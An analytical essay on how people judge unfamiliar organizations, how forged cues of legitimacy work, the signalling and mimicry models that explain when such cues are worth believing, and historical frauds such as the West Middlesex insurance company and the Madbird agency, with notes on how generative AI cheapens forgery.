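# Fabricated institutional legitimacy: the cues that make an organization look real, and what happens when AI can forge them

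## How people judge an organization they do not know

Fabricated institutional legitimacy is the forging of signs that make an organization look real, such as an office address, a page of staff portraits or a licence number. Fraudsters forged such signs on letterhead long before they forged them on websites. The forgeries work because people regularly deal with organizations they know only through a screen. A shopper pays a retailer in a city she has never visited, and a job applicant sends a passport scan to an employer whose office he will never see. Neither can inspect the premises or question the directors first, so both have to extend some trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains more generally that people need trust because nearly any practical plan draws on more information than one person can gather and verify.

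People judge an organization they do not know by cues, which are observable features that lead them to infer that it is real and honest. A mimic is a dishonest party that displays the cues of an honest one.

### Existence, identity and honesty

An organization is legitimate, in the narrow sense that matters for fraud, if it exists as it describes itself, is run by the people it names, and has the right to do what it offers. Sociologists use "legitimacy" more broadly, to mean a general perception that an organization's conduct is proper by its society's standards. A forger can create that perception for an organization that meets none of the three conditions.

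Someone deciding whether to pay an organization needs to know whether it exists, whether it is really behind the website or phone call, and whether it will deal honestly. Legitimacy in the narrow sense does not include honesty. For example, a licensed broker with real offices can still cheat its clients, and a club can handle its members' money scrupulously even if it is unregistered and meets in a church hall.

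The CA/Browser Forum's *Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) make the same distinction. Browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates wrote these rules for certificates that tie a website to a specific legal entity, identified by details such as name, place of business and registration number. The guidelines explicitly exclude any warranty that the entity is actively doing business, obeys the law, is honest or reputable, or is safe to deal with. A genuine certificate therefore confirms the organization's identity but only partly confirms its existence, since a company can stay registered for years with no staff and no trade.

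People make mistakes when they treat the answer to one question as the answer to another. A saver who finds a firm's licence on the regulator's website has learned that the firm exists, but not yet whether the person phoning him works for it.

### Where cues come from

A self-asserted cue is one that the organization can produce itself, without anyone else's agreement. On a team page, for example, whoever controls the site writes the biographies and chooses the faces. The *Stanford Guidelines for Web Credibility*, which the Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab published in 2002 as advice to honest site owners, mostly list such cues. They recommend a physical address, a photograph of the offices, experts' credentials, employee biographies that mention family or hobbies, a phone number and a professional-looking layout. They also recommend linking to supporting evidence, because doing so shows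 confidence even if nobody follows the links. The lab based the guidelines on three years of research with more than 4,500 people, so they are probably a fair guide to what persuaded visitors at the time.

Borrowed cues make an organization look credible by linking it to someone else's reputation. A common example is a row of client logos; others are a famous director, an award or another firm's licence number. A mimic copies these cues without the permission an honest organization would get.

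An independent record is information about the organization held by a party it does not control, such as a regulator, a bank or a court. For example, a financial regulator's register has an entry listing what a firm may sell. The licence number at the foot of the firm's own web page is not an independent record, and a visitor has to look it up in the register to find the entry.

| What the visitor sees | Kind of cue | Who could confirm it |
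|---|---|---|
| Visual design | Self-asserted | Nobody |
| Staff photographs | Self-asserted | Usually nobody |
| Named executives | Self-asserted; borrowed if the person is well known | A company register that lists directors |
| Testimonials | Self-asserted | The quoted customer, if there is one |
| Street address | Self-asserted | A company register |
| Telephone number | Self-asserted | A regulator that publishes firms' contact details |
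| Client logos | Borrowed | The client |
| Awards | Borrowed | The body that gives the award |
| Registration or licence number | Self-asserted; borrowed if it belongs to another firm | The register that issued it |
| Trust seal | Borrowed | The seal's issuer |
| Press coverage | Borrowed | The newspaper |

For design and portraits, which a visitor takes in within seconds, there is usually no record to consult.

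The description of a single item can contain both assertions and independent records that contradict them. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) searched Zenodo, a research repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, and found 1,655 papers from two journals that do not exist. The uploaders had entered publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99 percent of the registration timestamps, which a server assigns and uploaders cannot change, were from March and April 2026.

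Sources that look independent can also be fabricated. Lateral reading means judging a website by leaving it and seeing what other sources say about whoever runs it, and many people now do some version of this with a search engine. *An AI investment scam journey*, from Moneysmart, the consumer site of the Australian financial regulator ASIC, warns that fraudsters plant fake reviews and news articles where search results and AI-generated answers will pick them up. A review that a mimic wrote under another name is still a self-asserted cue, wherever it appears. Moneysmart therefore tells investors that a quick search is not enough and directs them to ASIC's official registers.

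### Why people rely on cues anyway

Relying on cues is often sensible. Full checking means finding the register entry, ringing the number that the regulator holds and perhaps paying for a credit report, and people don't do that for a purchase as small as a pair of socks. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2009) made a similar argument about computer security in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. A precaution is worthwhile only if it burdens users less than the harm it prevents. Suppose an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is a tenth of an hour per user per year, or just under one second a day. A daily precaution that takes longer than that uses more time than it saves.

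The same calculation applies to an unfamiliar shop. If one such shop in 200 is fake, a £30 order carries an expected loss of 15 pence, which does not justify spending ten minutes checking a company register. At the same odds, a £20,000 investment carries an expected loss of £100, which is enough to justify the check.

Herley's argument depends on conditions that often do not hold in institutional fraud. He was writing about passwords, phishing and browser warnings, at a time when American rules limited customers' liability for unauthorized transfers and banks absorbed most of the losses. In authorised push payment fraud, a fraudster tricks victims into sending the bank transfer themselves, so a guarantee that covers only unauthorized transfers does not apply. Someone whom a stranger has just telephoned about a bond also faces a much higher risk than the average saver. Herley also complained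 of a "real scarcity of data" on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do, so even a diligent buyer would have to guess at both when weighing the risk.

Vigilance also depends on how common fraud is. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) observes that if few people attempt mimicry, their targets have little incentive to try to detect it.

People's reliance on cues was also partly justified, because cues cost money to fake. The forging cost of a cue is what a dishonest organization must spend to display it without having earned it. An honest firm already has staff to photograph and customers to quote, so many of its cues cost almost nothing. A dishonest one had to pay separately for a website designer, a brochure writer and someone to answer the telephone, and any accomplice might reveal the fraud. Signalling theory, the branch of economics and biology that studies when a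 sign is worth believing, treats this difference in cost as its central variable.

Some cues were already easy to fake before AI models could generate them. *Attack Techniques*, a post by Eric Lawrence, a product manager on Microsoft's security software, describes a fake car-transport company whose portraits came mostly from stock-photo sites. One staff profile still contained the web template's placeholder text. Only one of the large photographs was AI-generated.

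### The trustworthiness recognition problem

When signs of legitimacy are easy to forge, honest organizations are harmed as well as their customers. An honest institution may be unable to show that it is trustworthy if a dishonest one can send the same signals. This is known as the trustworthiness recognition problem. For example, an honest lender and a dishonest one may have websites with the same sort of address, portraits and testimonials. A borrower who cannot tell them apart may choose the dishonest lender or avoid both. If he avoids both, the honest lender loses a customer and the borrower goes without a loan he could safely have taken.

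More reassurance from the honest lender does not help, since the crooked one can quickly copy the wording. The honest lender needs a sign that the other could not obtain without changing its conduct. The food hygiene rating for restaurants in England comes close. It is a score from 0 to 5 given after an official inspection, and the usual way to get a 5 is to run a clean kitchen. A cheat could print a false window sticker, but diners can check it against the score online. Even a genuine 5 covers only hygiene, so the restaurant may still overcharge.

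What makes a kitchen trustworthy has little to do with what makes a lender trustworthy, so lenders, employers and charities would each need a different test. This is one reason no general-purpose badge of honesty has solved the problem of judging an unfamiliar organization.

### Invented organizations and clone firms

An invented organization is a fake that copies no particular real body, so a search of an official register finds nothing unless the fraudsters incorporated it. A clone firm uses the name, licence number or staff of a real organization, so the same search finds a genuine entry and reassures the victim. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Carrowmore Financial Services (Clone)* (2026) warns of a clone whose operators combined an authorised firm's name and details with their own websites, email address and British telephone number. A clone can also copy more than one organization. The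 Irish Times' *Central Bank issues warning on unauthorised firm* reports one that used the names of a fund authorised in Ireland and a company authorised in Britain.

Looking up a name in the regulator's register exposes many invented organizations, but to detect a clone, the visitor must also compare the contact details there with those on the website or in the email. The Central Bank of Ireland (2022) described fraudsters who cloned an authorised firm, Fire Financial Services, and asked borrowers for upfront fees on loans that never came. A borrower who looked up only the name would have found the real firm. The visitor also has to reach the register from the regulator's own site, because a link from the firm could lead anywhere.

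Cloned and invented companies also differ in who has a reason to complain. A firm that has been cloned wants the clone taken down because its own name is at stake. Lawrence points out that an invented company harms no existing business, so no business has much incentive to get the site removed. He had looked into the fake transport company because someone complained that Microsoft's phishing filter failed to block it. The filter missed the site because such filters look for sites that impersonate other sites, which this one did not do. The two types may overlap, though, since Lawrence suspected that the fraudsters had chosen a sister site's name to exploit the reputation of a real business in New York.

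### What generative AI can and cannot supply

Generative AI makes nearly every self-asserted cue easier to forge. Image models make photorealistic portraits of people who do not exist, and language models write biographies to go with them. *PhishGen* (2026) found that language models can also build working websites that resemble those of real brands. According to Microsoft, fraudsters can now set up a shop site in minutes, with AI-written product descriptions and customer reviews, where a convincing one used to take days or weeks. AI can fake voices and live video too. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), scam workers describe AI-made photographs for their false personas and a laptop that swapped their faces during video calls. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found people using AI for the logos and marketing copy of cryptocurrency scams,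 but much of the work on these forums still involved copying, pasting and editing by hand. No model can by itself produce a bank's confirmation that an account belongs to a named company, an entry in a register that somebody else keeps, or a record of past activity. The operators of Lawrence's transport company could claim to have traded since 2002, but their web domain was new.

Banks and registries often act on documents that applicants send them, so the reliability of their records depends on how well they check those documents. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes AI-generated expense receipts with logos, typography and wear realistic enough to make checking by eye unreliable. If a clerk accepts a forgery of that quality, the result can be a genuine register entry that contains a false statement.

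### What each kind of evidence can prove

Formal models show what follows from their assumptions, for instance that a sign loses its value once mimics can also produce it, but they don't show how many mimics there are. Case histories show that a particular forgery deceived particular people. Because they cover only frauds that were eventually exposed, they can't be used to calculate a success rate and may not represent the most careful forgers. Surveys record which cues people believe they look at. Experiments can isolate the effect of one cue by changing it and holding the rest constant, but the participants are usually volunteers who lose nothing if they guess wrong.

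Which AI-built organizations get reported depends heavily on how investigators look for them. Brzozowski and Chung found fake staff pages and testimonials by searching for names that language models tend to give invented experts, such as Elena Vasquez. This method misses operators who changed the names, so the total could be far larger.

Crime and market data are broader, but they count only what someone reported or removed. ASIC took down more than 19,400 online scams in the 2025/26 financial year, 182 percent more than the year before, according to Moneysmart. More fraud or more active enforcement could explain the rise. The total also combines fake websites with phishing and social media advertisements, and does not separate out scams that used AI. Evaluations of defences can come closer to showing cause and effect if they compare losses with and without a given control and also check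 whether fraudsters who encountered it at one bank moved to another.

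## Models of when a sign of legitimacy is worth believing

### Spence's cost condition

The standard model of informative signs comes from the economics of hiring. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. Education distinguishes productive applicants from unproductive ones only if the productive ones need less money, time or effort to get it. If everyone needed the same amount of these, everyone would get the same amount of education.

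The same reasoning applies to organizations. Let *H* be what an honest organization gains when people believe a cue, and *h* what it spends to display the cue. Let *M* be what a mimic gains when people believe it, and *m* the forging cost. The cue separates honest from dishonest if

*h* < *H* and *m* > *M*.

Suppose a staffed office costs an honest lender £4,000 and brings in £10,000 of extra business. A fraudster could take £6,000 from borrowers before having to vanish, but renting and staffing a plausible office for that long would cost £8,000. Only honest lenders then have offices, so a borrower who sees one can rely on it as a sign of honesty. If fake photographs and a fake video tour convince borrowers just as well for £3,000, the fraudster can use them and make a £3,000 profit. The appearance of an office stops being a reliable sign once faking it costs less than £6,000.

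The cue becomes less useful to a borrower as more fraudsters copy it. Suppose that out of 100 lenders, 90 are honest and have an office, and ten are crooked and don't. If three of the crooked lenders can forge an office cheaply, 3 of the 93 lenders that seem to have one are crooked, or about 3 percent. Once forgery is free, all ten forge one and the figure rises to 10 percent, which is what the borrower would have guessed without looking.

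Spence's example has two groups of applicants, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group one half. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive group gets no education if *y\** is above 1, and the more productive group gets *y\** units if *y\** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups completely, and the employer's experience after hiring confirms the belief that applicants who meet the threshold are worth 2 and the rest are worth 1.

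Even perfect sorting can leave productive applicants worse off than no sorting. With the threshold at 1.5, they keep 1.25 after paying for their education. If nobody studied and half the applicants were productive, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. Honest firms can likewise spend more on looking honest than they would lose if customers treated all firms alike, so they do not always lose when an expensive cue stops working.

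The employer in this model hires repeatedly and learns from each hire, while applicants rarely enter the market. Online fraud reverses these positions. A saver may choose an unfamiliar broker once in ten years, while the people running a fake brokerage see every day which version of their website brings in deposits.

### What happens as the cost difference shrinks

*Signaling theory evolving* distinguishes the cost of producing a sign from the cost of displaying it. An honest firm with a team page pays only to display its team, while a mimic must also produce a team or something that passes for one. Synthetic faces, which are AI-made portraits, remove most of that extra cost, so the mimic pays about as much as the honest firm.

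*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models people who can earn a signal through effort or buy it. When they buy, each additional unit costs everyone the same, whatever their ability, so each buyer is equally content with any signal level within a range. The signal still ranks buyers correctly only if each one picks the level in that range that matches their ability, and the costs give them no reason to.

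Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that people can make without expense, effort or penalty. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) shows that communication comes arbitrarily close to this case as the expense, effort or penalty involved in misreporting shrinks toward zero. Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides want much the same thing, as when a shop posts its opening hours, but a thief and a saver want different things.

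A costly signal does not always help. *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2013) reports laboratory trust games run in Britain, Russia and Switzerland. Some players could expect repeated dealings and so had a reason to behave well, while others could gain more by cheating at once. Both kinds could spend money on a signal before their partner decided whether to trust them. Most of the model's predictions held up, but the chance to signal did not raise the overall level of trust, and under some conditions it lowered it. The experimenters attribute this to the many players who behaved honestly despite having a reason to cheat. Demanding expensive proof from everyone may therefore do more harm than good where most strangers are already honest.

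### Hidden properties and visible signs

Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta applied Spence's idea to trust in their essay "Trust in Signs" (2001). Trust rests on *krypta*, their term for properties that nobody can observe, such as honesty. People can see only cues, which they call *manifesta*. *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets* (Beckert, 2005) includes clothing, body language and corporate logos among these cues.

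Someone deciding whether to trust a lender therefore has to judge both whether the lender is honest and whether the signs of its honesty are genuine. Bacharach and Gambetta address the second problem with Spence's condition, which holds that a sign is secure against mimicry if those who have the hidden property have the means to display it and opportunists do not. Under this condition, whether a team page is worth believing depends on how much money and effort someone with no team would need to put one up.

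Identity is also a hidden property, and it is the only one a clone firm has to forge. A saver may be right that the real broker is honest and still lose his money to the clone.

Gambetta later studied taxi drivers in Belfast and New York, who have seconds to decide whether a stranger is a passenger or a robber. They can at least see the stranger's face and the street he is standing in, while a website visitor sees only what the owner chose to upload.

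Beckert doubts that people can read signs as rationally as this account requires. Signs multiply too fast for anyone to interpret them all, and because everyone knows which ones persuade, they all invest in those signs until the signs no longer distinguish anyone. He also cites the economist Partha Dasgupta's point that a dishonest party may be able to spend more on signs than an honest one, which bears directly on financial fraud.

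On a £20,000 investment, a broker who charges a 1 percent fee earns £200, while a thief keeps all £20,000, so the thief can spend up to 100 times as much to win that client. The broker's best response is a sign of legitimacy that takes years of repeat business to pay off, because the thief won't stay that long.

The amount of signalling is a poor guide too. In an experiment reported in *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Székely, 2014), players divided money with someone else, then learned that future partners would see an imprecise report of how generous they had been. They could choose to make a second division, which partners would see accurately. Clearly generous and clearly miserly players mostly declined. Those in the middle were most likely to accept, many of them to avoid being mistaken for misers. By analogy, an honest but little-known lender may do more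 to reassure customers than a famous bank does.

### Fearon's mimicry game

The employer in Spence's model cannot investigate applicants, but a customer can call a regulator or search a register. The political scientist James Fearon adds the option to investigate in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, where he compares mimicry to bluffing in poker. His examples include minors with fake identity cards and people who understate their income to the tax office.

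In the game, a target meets a party that looks honest. Honest parties look honest at no cost. A potential mimic first decides whether to pay the forging cost, which varies from one mimic to another. The target then decides whether to check. The quantities are:

- *d*, the cost of a check
- *l*, the target's loss if a mimic gets through
- *p*, the chance that a mimic survives a check
- *v*, the mimic's gain from getting through
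- *c*, the mimic's penalty if the check exposes it
- *e\**, the forging cost of the marginal mimic, who just breaks even

Let *s* be the share of mimics among parties that look honest. A target who does not check expects to lose *sl*. One who checks pays *d* and still expects to lose *spl*, because some mimics survive. The two costs are equal when *sl*(1 − *p*) = *d*, which gives

*s* = *d* / [*l*(1 − *p*)].

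If mimics are more common than this level, every target wants to check, which drives mimics away. If they are rarer, no target bothers to check, and mimics return.

The checking rate, *r*, comes from the mimic's side. A check exposes a mimic with probability *r*(1 − *p*), and exposure costs it both the gain and the penalty. Its expected profit is therefore *v* − *r*(1 − *p*)(*v* + *c*), less the forging cost. Setting that to zero for the marginal mimic gives

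*r* = (*v* − *e\**) / [(1 − *p*)(*v* + *c*)].

The share of mimics depends only on the target's costs and the quality of the check. A heavier penalty does not change that share but leads targets to check less. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) uses the same logic to explain why many field studies do not find less crime where punishments are harsher.

### What cheap forgery changes

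Suppose a check costs £20, a successful fraud costs the target £2,000, and a mimic gains £1,500 if it gets through and loses £1,500 if exposed. One mimic in five survives a check. The table shows what happens first when the marginal cost of forging falls from £1,000 to £100, and then when forgers also learn to beat half of all checks.

| | *e\** = £1,000, *p* = 0.2 | *e\** = £100, *p* = 0.2 | *e\** = £100, *p* = 0.5 |
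|---|---|---|---|
| Mimics among honest-looking parties | 1.25% | 1.25% | 2% |
| Parties checked | 21% | 58% | 93% |
| Chance that a mimic gets through | 83% | 53% | 53% |
| Successful frauds per 10,000 encounters | 104 | 67 | 107 |
| Cost of checks per encounter | £4.17 | £11.67 | £18.67 |
| Fraud losses per encounter | £20.83 | £13.33 | £21.33 |
| Total cost per encounter | £25 | £25 | £40 |

Cheaper surface forgery nearly triples checking but doesn't change the share of mimics. Successful fraud falls because targets check more mimics, and the target's total cost stays at £25. Forgery that defeats the check is worse for the target because it raises the share of mimics, the number of successful frauds and the target's total cost. On these assumptions, a fake team page is mostly a nuisance that forces people to consult a register, while a forged document that gets a false entry into the register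 lets more fraud through.

The marginal forging cost is a result of the game, so nobody can lower it directly. Suppose one party in ten would become a mimic if it were profitable. If the mimic share is 1.25 percent, about 11 percent of these potential mimics try. Before AI, the 11 percent with the lowest costs could forge for £1,000 or less, and afterwards they can do it for £100 or less. In the last column about 18 percent try, so the marginal cost stays at £100 only if that larger group can forge for £100 or less.

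### When nobody checks and when everybody does

These results hold only where targets check some parties and not others. A £30 order from an unfamiliar shop usually doesn't meet that condition. If a check takes £5 worth of the buyer's time and misses one fake in five, it is worthwhile only when more than 21 percent of such shops are fake. Below that level nobody checks, and every mimic that gains more than it spends on forgery goes ahead. Cheaper forgery then directly increases fraud. If it raises the share of fake shops from 5 to 10 percent, losses double, but checking is still not worth the buyer's time.

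At the other extreme, targets check everyone and some mimics try anyway. A mimic certain to be checked expects to gain *pv* − (1 − *p*)*c* before forging costs. This is zero in the table's last column, so that example is on the boundary of this case. If the survival rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected gain becomes £300. If AI has brought every potential mimic's forging cost below that, they all try. Mimics then make up 10 percent of honest-looking parties, and the target's cost reaches £140 per encounter. Fraud occurs in 600 of every 10,000 encounters, more than five times as many as when the survival rate was 0.5.

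Fearon also considers targets who can commit in advance to checking everyone. With the numbers in the table's first column, no mimic would then try, and the target would pay £20 per encounter instead of £25. This promise is hard to keep because once the mimics have gone, every check looks like a waste of money. A bank can build a check into its payment system, but an individual shopper has no comparable way to commit herself, or to tell fraudsters that she has.

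### Where the assumptions fail

The results in the example depend heavily on the £1,500 penalty. A fraudster abroad who is exposed may lose only a web page. If the penalty is zero, a mimic who is certain to be checked still expects to make £300, before the cost of forging, because the check catches only four in five. If all potential mimics can forge for less than £300, they all try, and 200 of every 10,000 encounters end in fraud even though targets check everyone.

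Targets also need to know how common mimics are. A bank that runs thousands of checks can count how many expose a mimic, and in the example checking is worthwhile if more than one in a hundred does. A saver who checks two firms in a lifetime has too few results to estimate the rate. Fearon suspects that people overrate their skill at detection because they usually never learn about the mimics who fooled them. Such people check too little, and mimics who share information can exploit this.

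The party best placed to check may also not bear the full loss. If a fraud costs a customer £2,000 but a website host only £200, a £20 check is worthwhile for the host only once 12.5 percent of its clients are mimics, ten times the share at which it would be worthwhile for the customer. Individual customers face a milder version of this problem, because whoever makes a check pays its whole cost, while the check also helps deter fraud against everyone else.

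Slow adjustment may matter most while forging costs are falling quickly. In Fearon's simulations, checking and mimicry settle quickly unless targets overreact. But if every forging cost in the example dropped below £300 overnight while targets kept checking 21 percent of parties, all the potential mimics would find forging worth trying. Successful frauds would jump from 104 to 833 per 10,000 encounters until checking caught up. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) provides some evidence of such a lag. It reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the wide use of generative AI.

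Real checks also wrongly flag some honest parties, a possibility excluded from the game. If a check flags 5 percent of honest parties, checking 10,000 parties at the original mimic share catches 100 mimics and flags 494 honest organizations. About five of every six warnings would be false, and new firms with little history would probably receive many of those false warnings.

Even where the game seems to fit, its numbers can be far off. The American tax authority audited about one return in 130 when Fearon was writing. For that rate to deter cheating as the game describes, taxpayers would have to consider getting caught about 130 times as bad as cheating is profitable. Fearon thought it more likely that Congress kept audits rare because voters dislike them. The formulas are therefore more useful for predicting whether fraud and checking will rise or fall than for predicting how much of either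 to expect.

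## Case histories from before generative AI

Modellers choose the forging costs in their models, but case histories provide a few real prices. They also show which checks people tried and what happened as a result. The five frauds described here did not depend on generative AI, and each forged a different cue: a board of directors, a team of colleagues, a group of accrediting bodies, a chief executive, and a bank's confirmation of a balance.

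### A board of directors for hire

The Independent and West Middlesex Fire and Life Insurance Company opened in London in 1836. It sold insurance policies and annuities, which pay a yearly income for life in return for a lump sum. A customer might depend on the company for forty years, but few could expect to meet its directors. In *Numbers, character and trust in early Victorian Britain*, the historian James Taylor (2011) argues that investors tended to judge companies by what they took to be the directors' character.

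In *Annals, Anecdotes and Legends* (1853), a history of life assurance, Francis describes one founder, evidently Thomas Knowles, as an old man who had been a smuggler and a shoemaker. He describes the other, William Hole, as a candle-maker who had also smuggled, worked as a footman and gone bankrupt. MoneyWeek's *Great frauds in history* adds that Knowles had become insolvent twice and spent several months in a debtors' prison.

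The founders' own names would have attracted nobody, so they filled the prospectus with the surnames of London's great bankers, brewers and merchants. It listed directors named Drummond, Perkins, Smith, Price and Lloyd, but with different initials from the well-known men. A reader in a provincial town who saw the name Drummond would think of the banking family, and the founders could say they had meant a different Drummond.

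Hole needed people to sit at the boardroom table and sign the deeds. He recruited his brother-in-law, a bell-hanger named Taylor, at 100 guineas (£105) a year, on condition that he came when required and did not get drunk. William Wilson, who had applied for a menial job, became a director at five shillings a week. A boy of sixteen ran errands, swept the floors and signed annuity deeds for thousands of pounds. The auditor was also the porter. On board days they had to wear their Sunday clothes, with brooches and rings, or pay a fine of half a crown, half of Wilson's weekly wage.

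Taylor and Wilson together cost £118 a year, a little under £11,000 in modern money at the rate MoneyWeek uses for the company's takings. The founders boasted of taking £40,000 in one year.

They spent far more on other cues. The company had an office off Portman Square in London and handsome branches in Dublin, Edinburgh and Glasgow, and it advertised in newspapers and on walls all over the country. It paid its agents 25 percent commission when other insurers paid 5 percent. Only an insurer that doesn't intend to pay claims can give away a quarter of its income for long, so this is an early instance of Dasgupta's point that a dishonest party may be able to outspend an honest one. The founders carefully chose respectable agents, so many customers heard about the company from someone with a good local reputation. One agent visited London to examine the company's affairs, came back convinced,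 and wrote to worried customers that it had £63,000 in the Bank of England and £375,000 of paid-up capital.

The company had an account at the Bank of England and listed the Bank among its selling points. The account was a genuine cue, but it showed only that the founders had deposited some money.

### Prices that were too good

Anyone who could do the arithmetic could tell from the company's terms that it was a fraud. A man of 30 could pay £1,000 for an annuity of £80 a year and spend £17 10s of that each year insuring his life, so that his heirs would get the £1,000 back when he died. That left him £62 10s a year, or 6.25 percent, with his capital apparently safe. The same pair of contracts from a rival company yielded about 1.5 percent, according to MoneyWeek.

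The company's record of paying annuities on time proved little, because it could pay customers with their own money. Even uninvested, a lump sum of £1,000 covers £62 10s a year for 16 years. A cautious saver who waited two or three years to see whether his neighbour's annuity arrived would have found a good payment record and wrongly concluded that the company was sound. The founders shortened the company's life by spending on carriages, liveried servants and so much wine that it later took two waggons to remove it.

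Other insurers understood the arithmetic. Francis says they could have shown that the company was bound to fail, and he blames them for not going to the authorities. But the authorities might not have believed them. The established insurers had spent the previous decade complaining about nearly every new competitor, so another complaint would have sounded like self-interest.

### Questions the founders could not answer

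A rich man considering a large investment sent his solicitor to ask about the directors and the capital. Knowles admitted at once that the directors were not the famous men whose names they shared and that the capital was less than a million pounds, but he insisted that the directors were respectable and the capital sufficient. The solicitor then asked where the directors lived and where the capital was invested. Knowles refused to say, and the solicitor kept his client's money out of the company.

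The question about addresses worked because anyone could easily have disproved a made-up answer by calling at the house and finding a stranger or a bell-hanger there. But it protected only one investor. The solicitor had done his job once his client was safe, and the company went on taking money from people who had no solicitor. Francis mentions a governess who had put a small inheritance into a deferred annuity, and a family who had gone without a servant for forty years to save enough to retire.

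Peter Mackenzie, who edited the *Scottish Reformers' Gazette* in Glasgow, had printed the company's advertisements. He became suspicious after noticing that the same three people signed every policy, although the company claimed a long list of directors, and that no addresses accompanied their names. The company had also quoted Sir John Rae Reid, the Governor of the Bank of England, in its favour. When Mackenzie wrote to Reid to check, Reid replied that he knew nothing of the people concerned. Knowles had in fact asked Reid to become a director, offering help with voters in Reid's constituency of Dover. Reid turned him down and told him to take the company's account elsewhere.

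Mackenzie also wondered whether the company had grown out of an earlier one that had advertised the Duke of Wellington as its patron. He wrote to the duke, who answered that he had not allowed that company or any similar one to use his name. These letters were an early form of lateral reading. They cost little to send, and the founders could not control the replies.

### Libel actions and the price of exposure

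Mackenzie published his first article, headed "Exposure", in March 1839. Policyholders in Glasgow ran to the local office, where the staff told them that jealous rivals were spreading slander. The company bought more advertising and gave its lawyer £2,000 to try to ruin Mackenzie, about 17 times the yearly cost of two of its directors, Taylor and Wilson.

Rawlings (2018), in *A Sacred Trust for the Future*, counts eight libel actions by the company. Those against Mackenzie claimed a total of £20,000 in damages. The company lost at least one of them and promptly began another, and the affair left Mackenzie £1,300 out of pocket. An action for damages cost another critic, the insurance manager Barber Beaumont, £100 after he wrote to *The Times* about the company and attacked its high commissions in a Scottish newspaper. According to Talking Biz News, the company also tried to bribe journalists,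 who refused the money, and Mackenzie's paper hired detectives.

The offices had closed by the end of 1840, about 21 months after Mackenzie's first article. According to MoneyWeek, a libel suit allowed the company to keep taking money for part of that time. Even if takings had fallen to a quarter of the £40,000 a year the founders boasted of, the company would have taken in about £17,500 over those 21 months, nearly nine times the sum the founders set aside to fight Mackenzie.

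Mackenzie's case was an extreme example of the incentive problem in Fearon's model, where the person who makes a check bears the burden and everyone else shares the benefit. He paid £1,300 to expose a company that took roughly £200,000 to £250,000 from the public. Most people with the same suspicions would sensibly have said nothing. One victim denounced the directors in front of their dinner guests, but the guests ignored him, and he had to leave for fear of violence.

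The law gave the authorities little power to act against a company that was still paying its debts. Mackenzie therefore sent a report of one of the libel trials to Sir Peter Laurie, a City of London magistrate. Laurie asked the Bank of England about the company, and someone there told him that its owners were the greatest swindlers London had ever seen. He repeated the accusation from the bench, and people took it far more seriously than they had when it appeared in a Glasgow newspaper. Knowles and Hole had by then quarrelled, and Hole was threatening to give the company's secrets to Mackenzie. Early in 1841 *The Times* sent a clerk to collect payment for an advertisement, and he found the company's office empty.

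A parliamentary committee then looked into company law and learned that other companies had also listed directors who did not exist, or real people who had never agreed to serve. An act of 1844 required companies to register the names and details of those behind them. Francis thought the act barely restrained unsound insurers and even helped them in one respect, since promoters could now quote an act of Parliament in their favour. Taylor also judges that the reforms failed.

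### Madbird's invented colleagues

Madbird was a London design agency that claimed to have been in business for ten years. Its owner, Ali Ayad, recruited staff during the Covid pandemic. The BBC's *Jobfished*, based on a year-long investigation, found that he had registered the company on 23 September 2020, the day he interviewed one of its first sales managers.

At least six of Madbird's most senior employees did not exist. The supposed co-founder, Dave Stanfield, had a LinkedIn profile and sent emails to staff, but his portrait showed a beehive maker in Prague who had never heard of Madbird. Someone logged in to a company video meeting as Nigel White, a designer. His picture showed a model and was among the first results for "ginger man" in a stock-photo library. The fake staff's biographies and a document that Madbird used to pitch for work came from the website of Hatched, a real London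 agency. Madbird listed 42 brands as former clients, including Nike and the Tate galleries. The BBC contacted all 42, and none of those that replied had worked with Madbird.

These forgeries probably took time but cost almost no money. Whoever made them copied the photographs and the portfolio from the internet, and only had to write emails and maintain a few profiles. A living impostor, like the bell-hanger at the West Middlesex, would have expected to be paid.

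The most persuasive people at Madbird were the real ones, more than 50 recruits who worked from home and met on Zoom. A newcomer who joined a call of about 40 people saw many genuine colleagues working hard and had no particular reason to wonder about the participants who kept their cameras off. The recruits also made the company look real to outsiders, and one of them pitched it to 10,000 possible clients in five months. A forger who can persuade honest people to join does not have to fake their manner or sincerity, and they will pass any test of whether they exist.

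Madbird did not pay them either. Under their contracts, they would earn only commission for the first six months and then a salary, which for most was about £35,000. By February 2021 no client had signed a contract, so nobody had earned anything. New staff wrongly assumed that their managers were on salaries. Some went into debt to keep working, and leaving seemed to make less sense as the end of the six months approached. At least a dozen recruits outside Britain also hoped that Madbird would sponsor their visas.

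Gemma Brett, the designer who exposed Madbird, had worked there for two weeks when she looked up the office to see what her commute would be like after the pandemic. Google Street View showed a block of flats in Kensington instead of the busy studio in the company's videos. An estate agent listing a flat in the building told her that it was purely residential. Brett and a colleague, Antonia Stuart, then ran reverse image searches, which show where else a picture appears online. They found that almost all of the design work was stolen and that some of their colleagues did not exist.

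Both searches were free, and any recruit could have made them before accepting the job. The company register would also have helped, but only a recruit who read the date would have noticed the problem. Madbird's entry at Companies House was genuine, so anyone who checked only that the company was registered would have been reassured.

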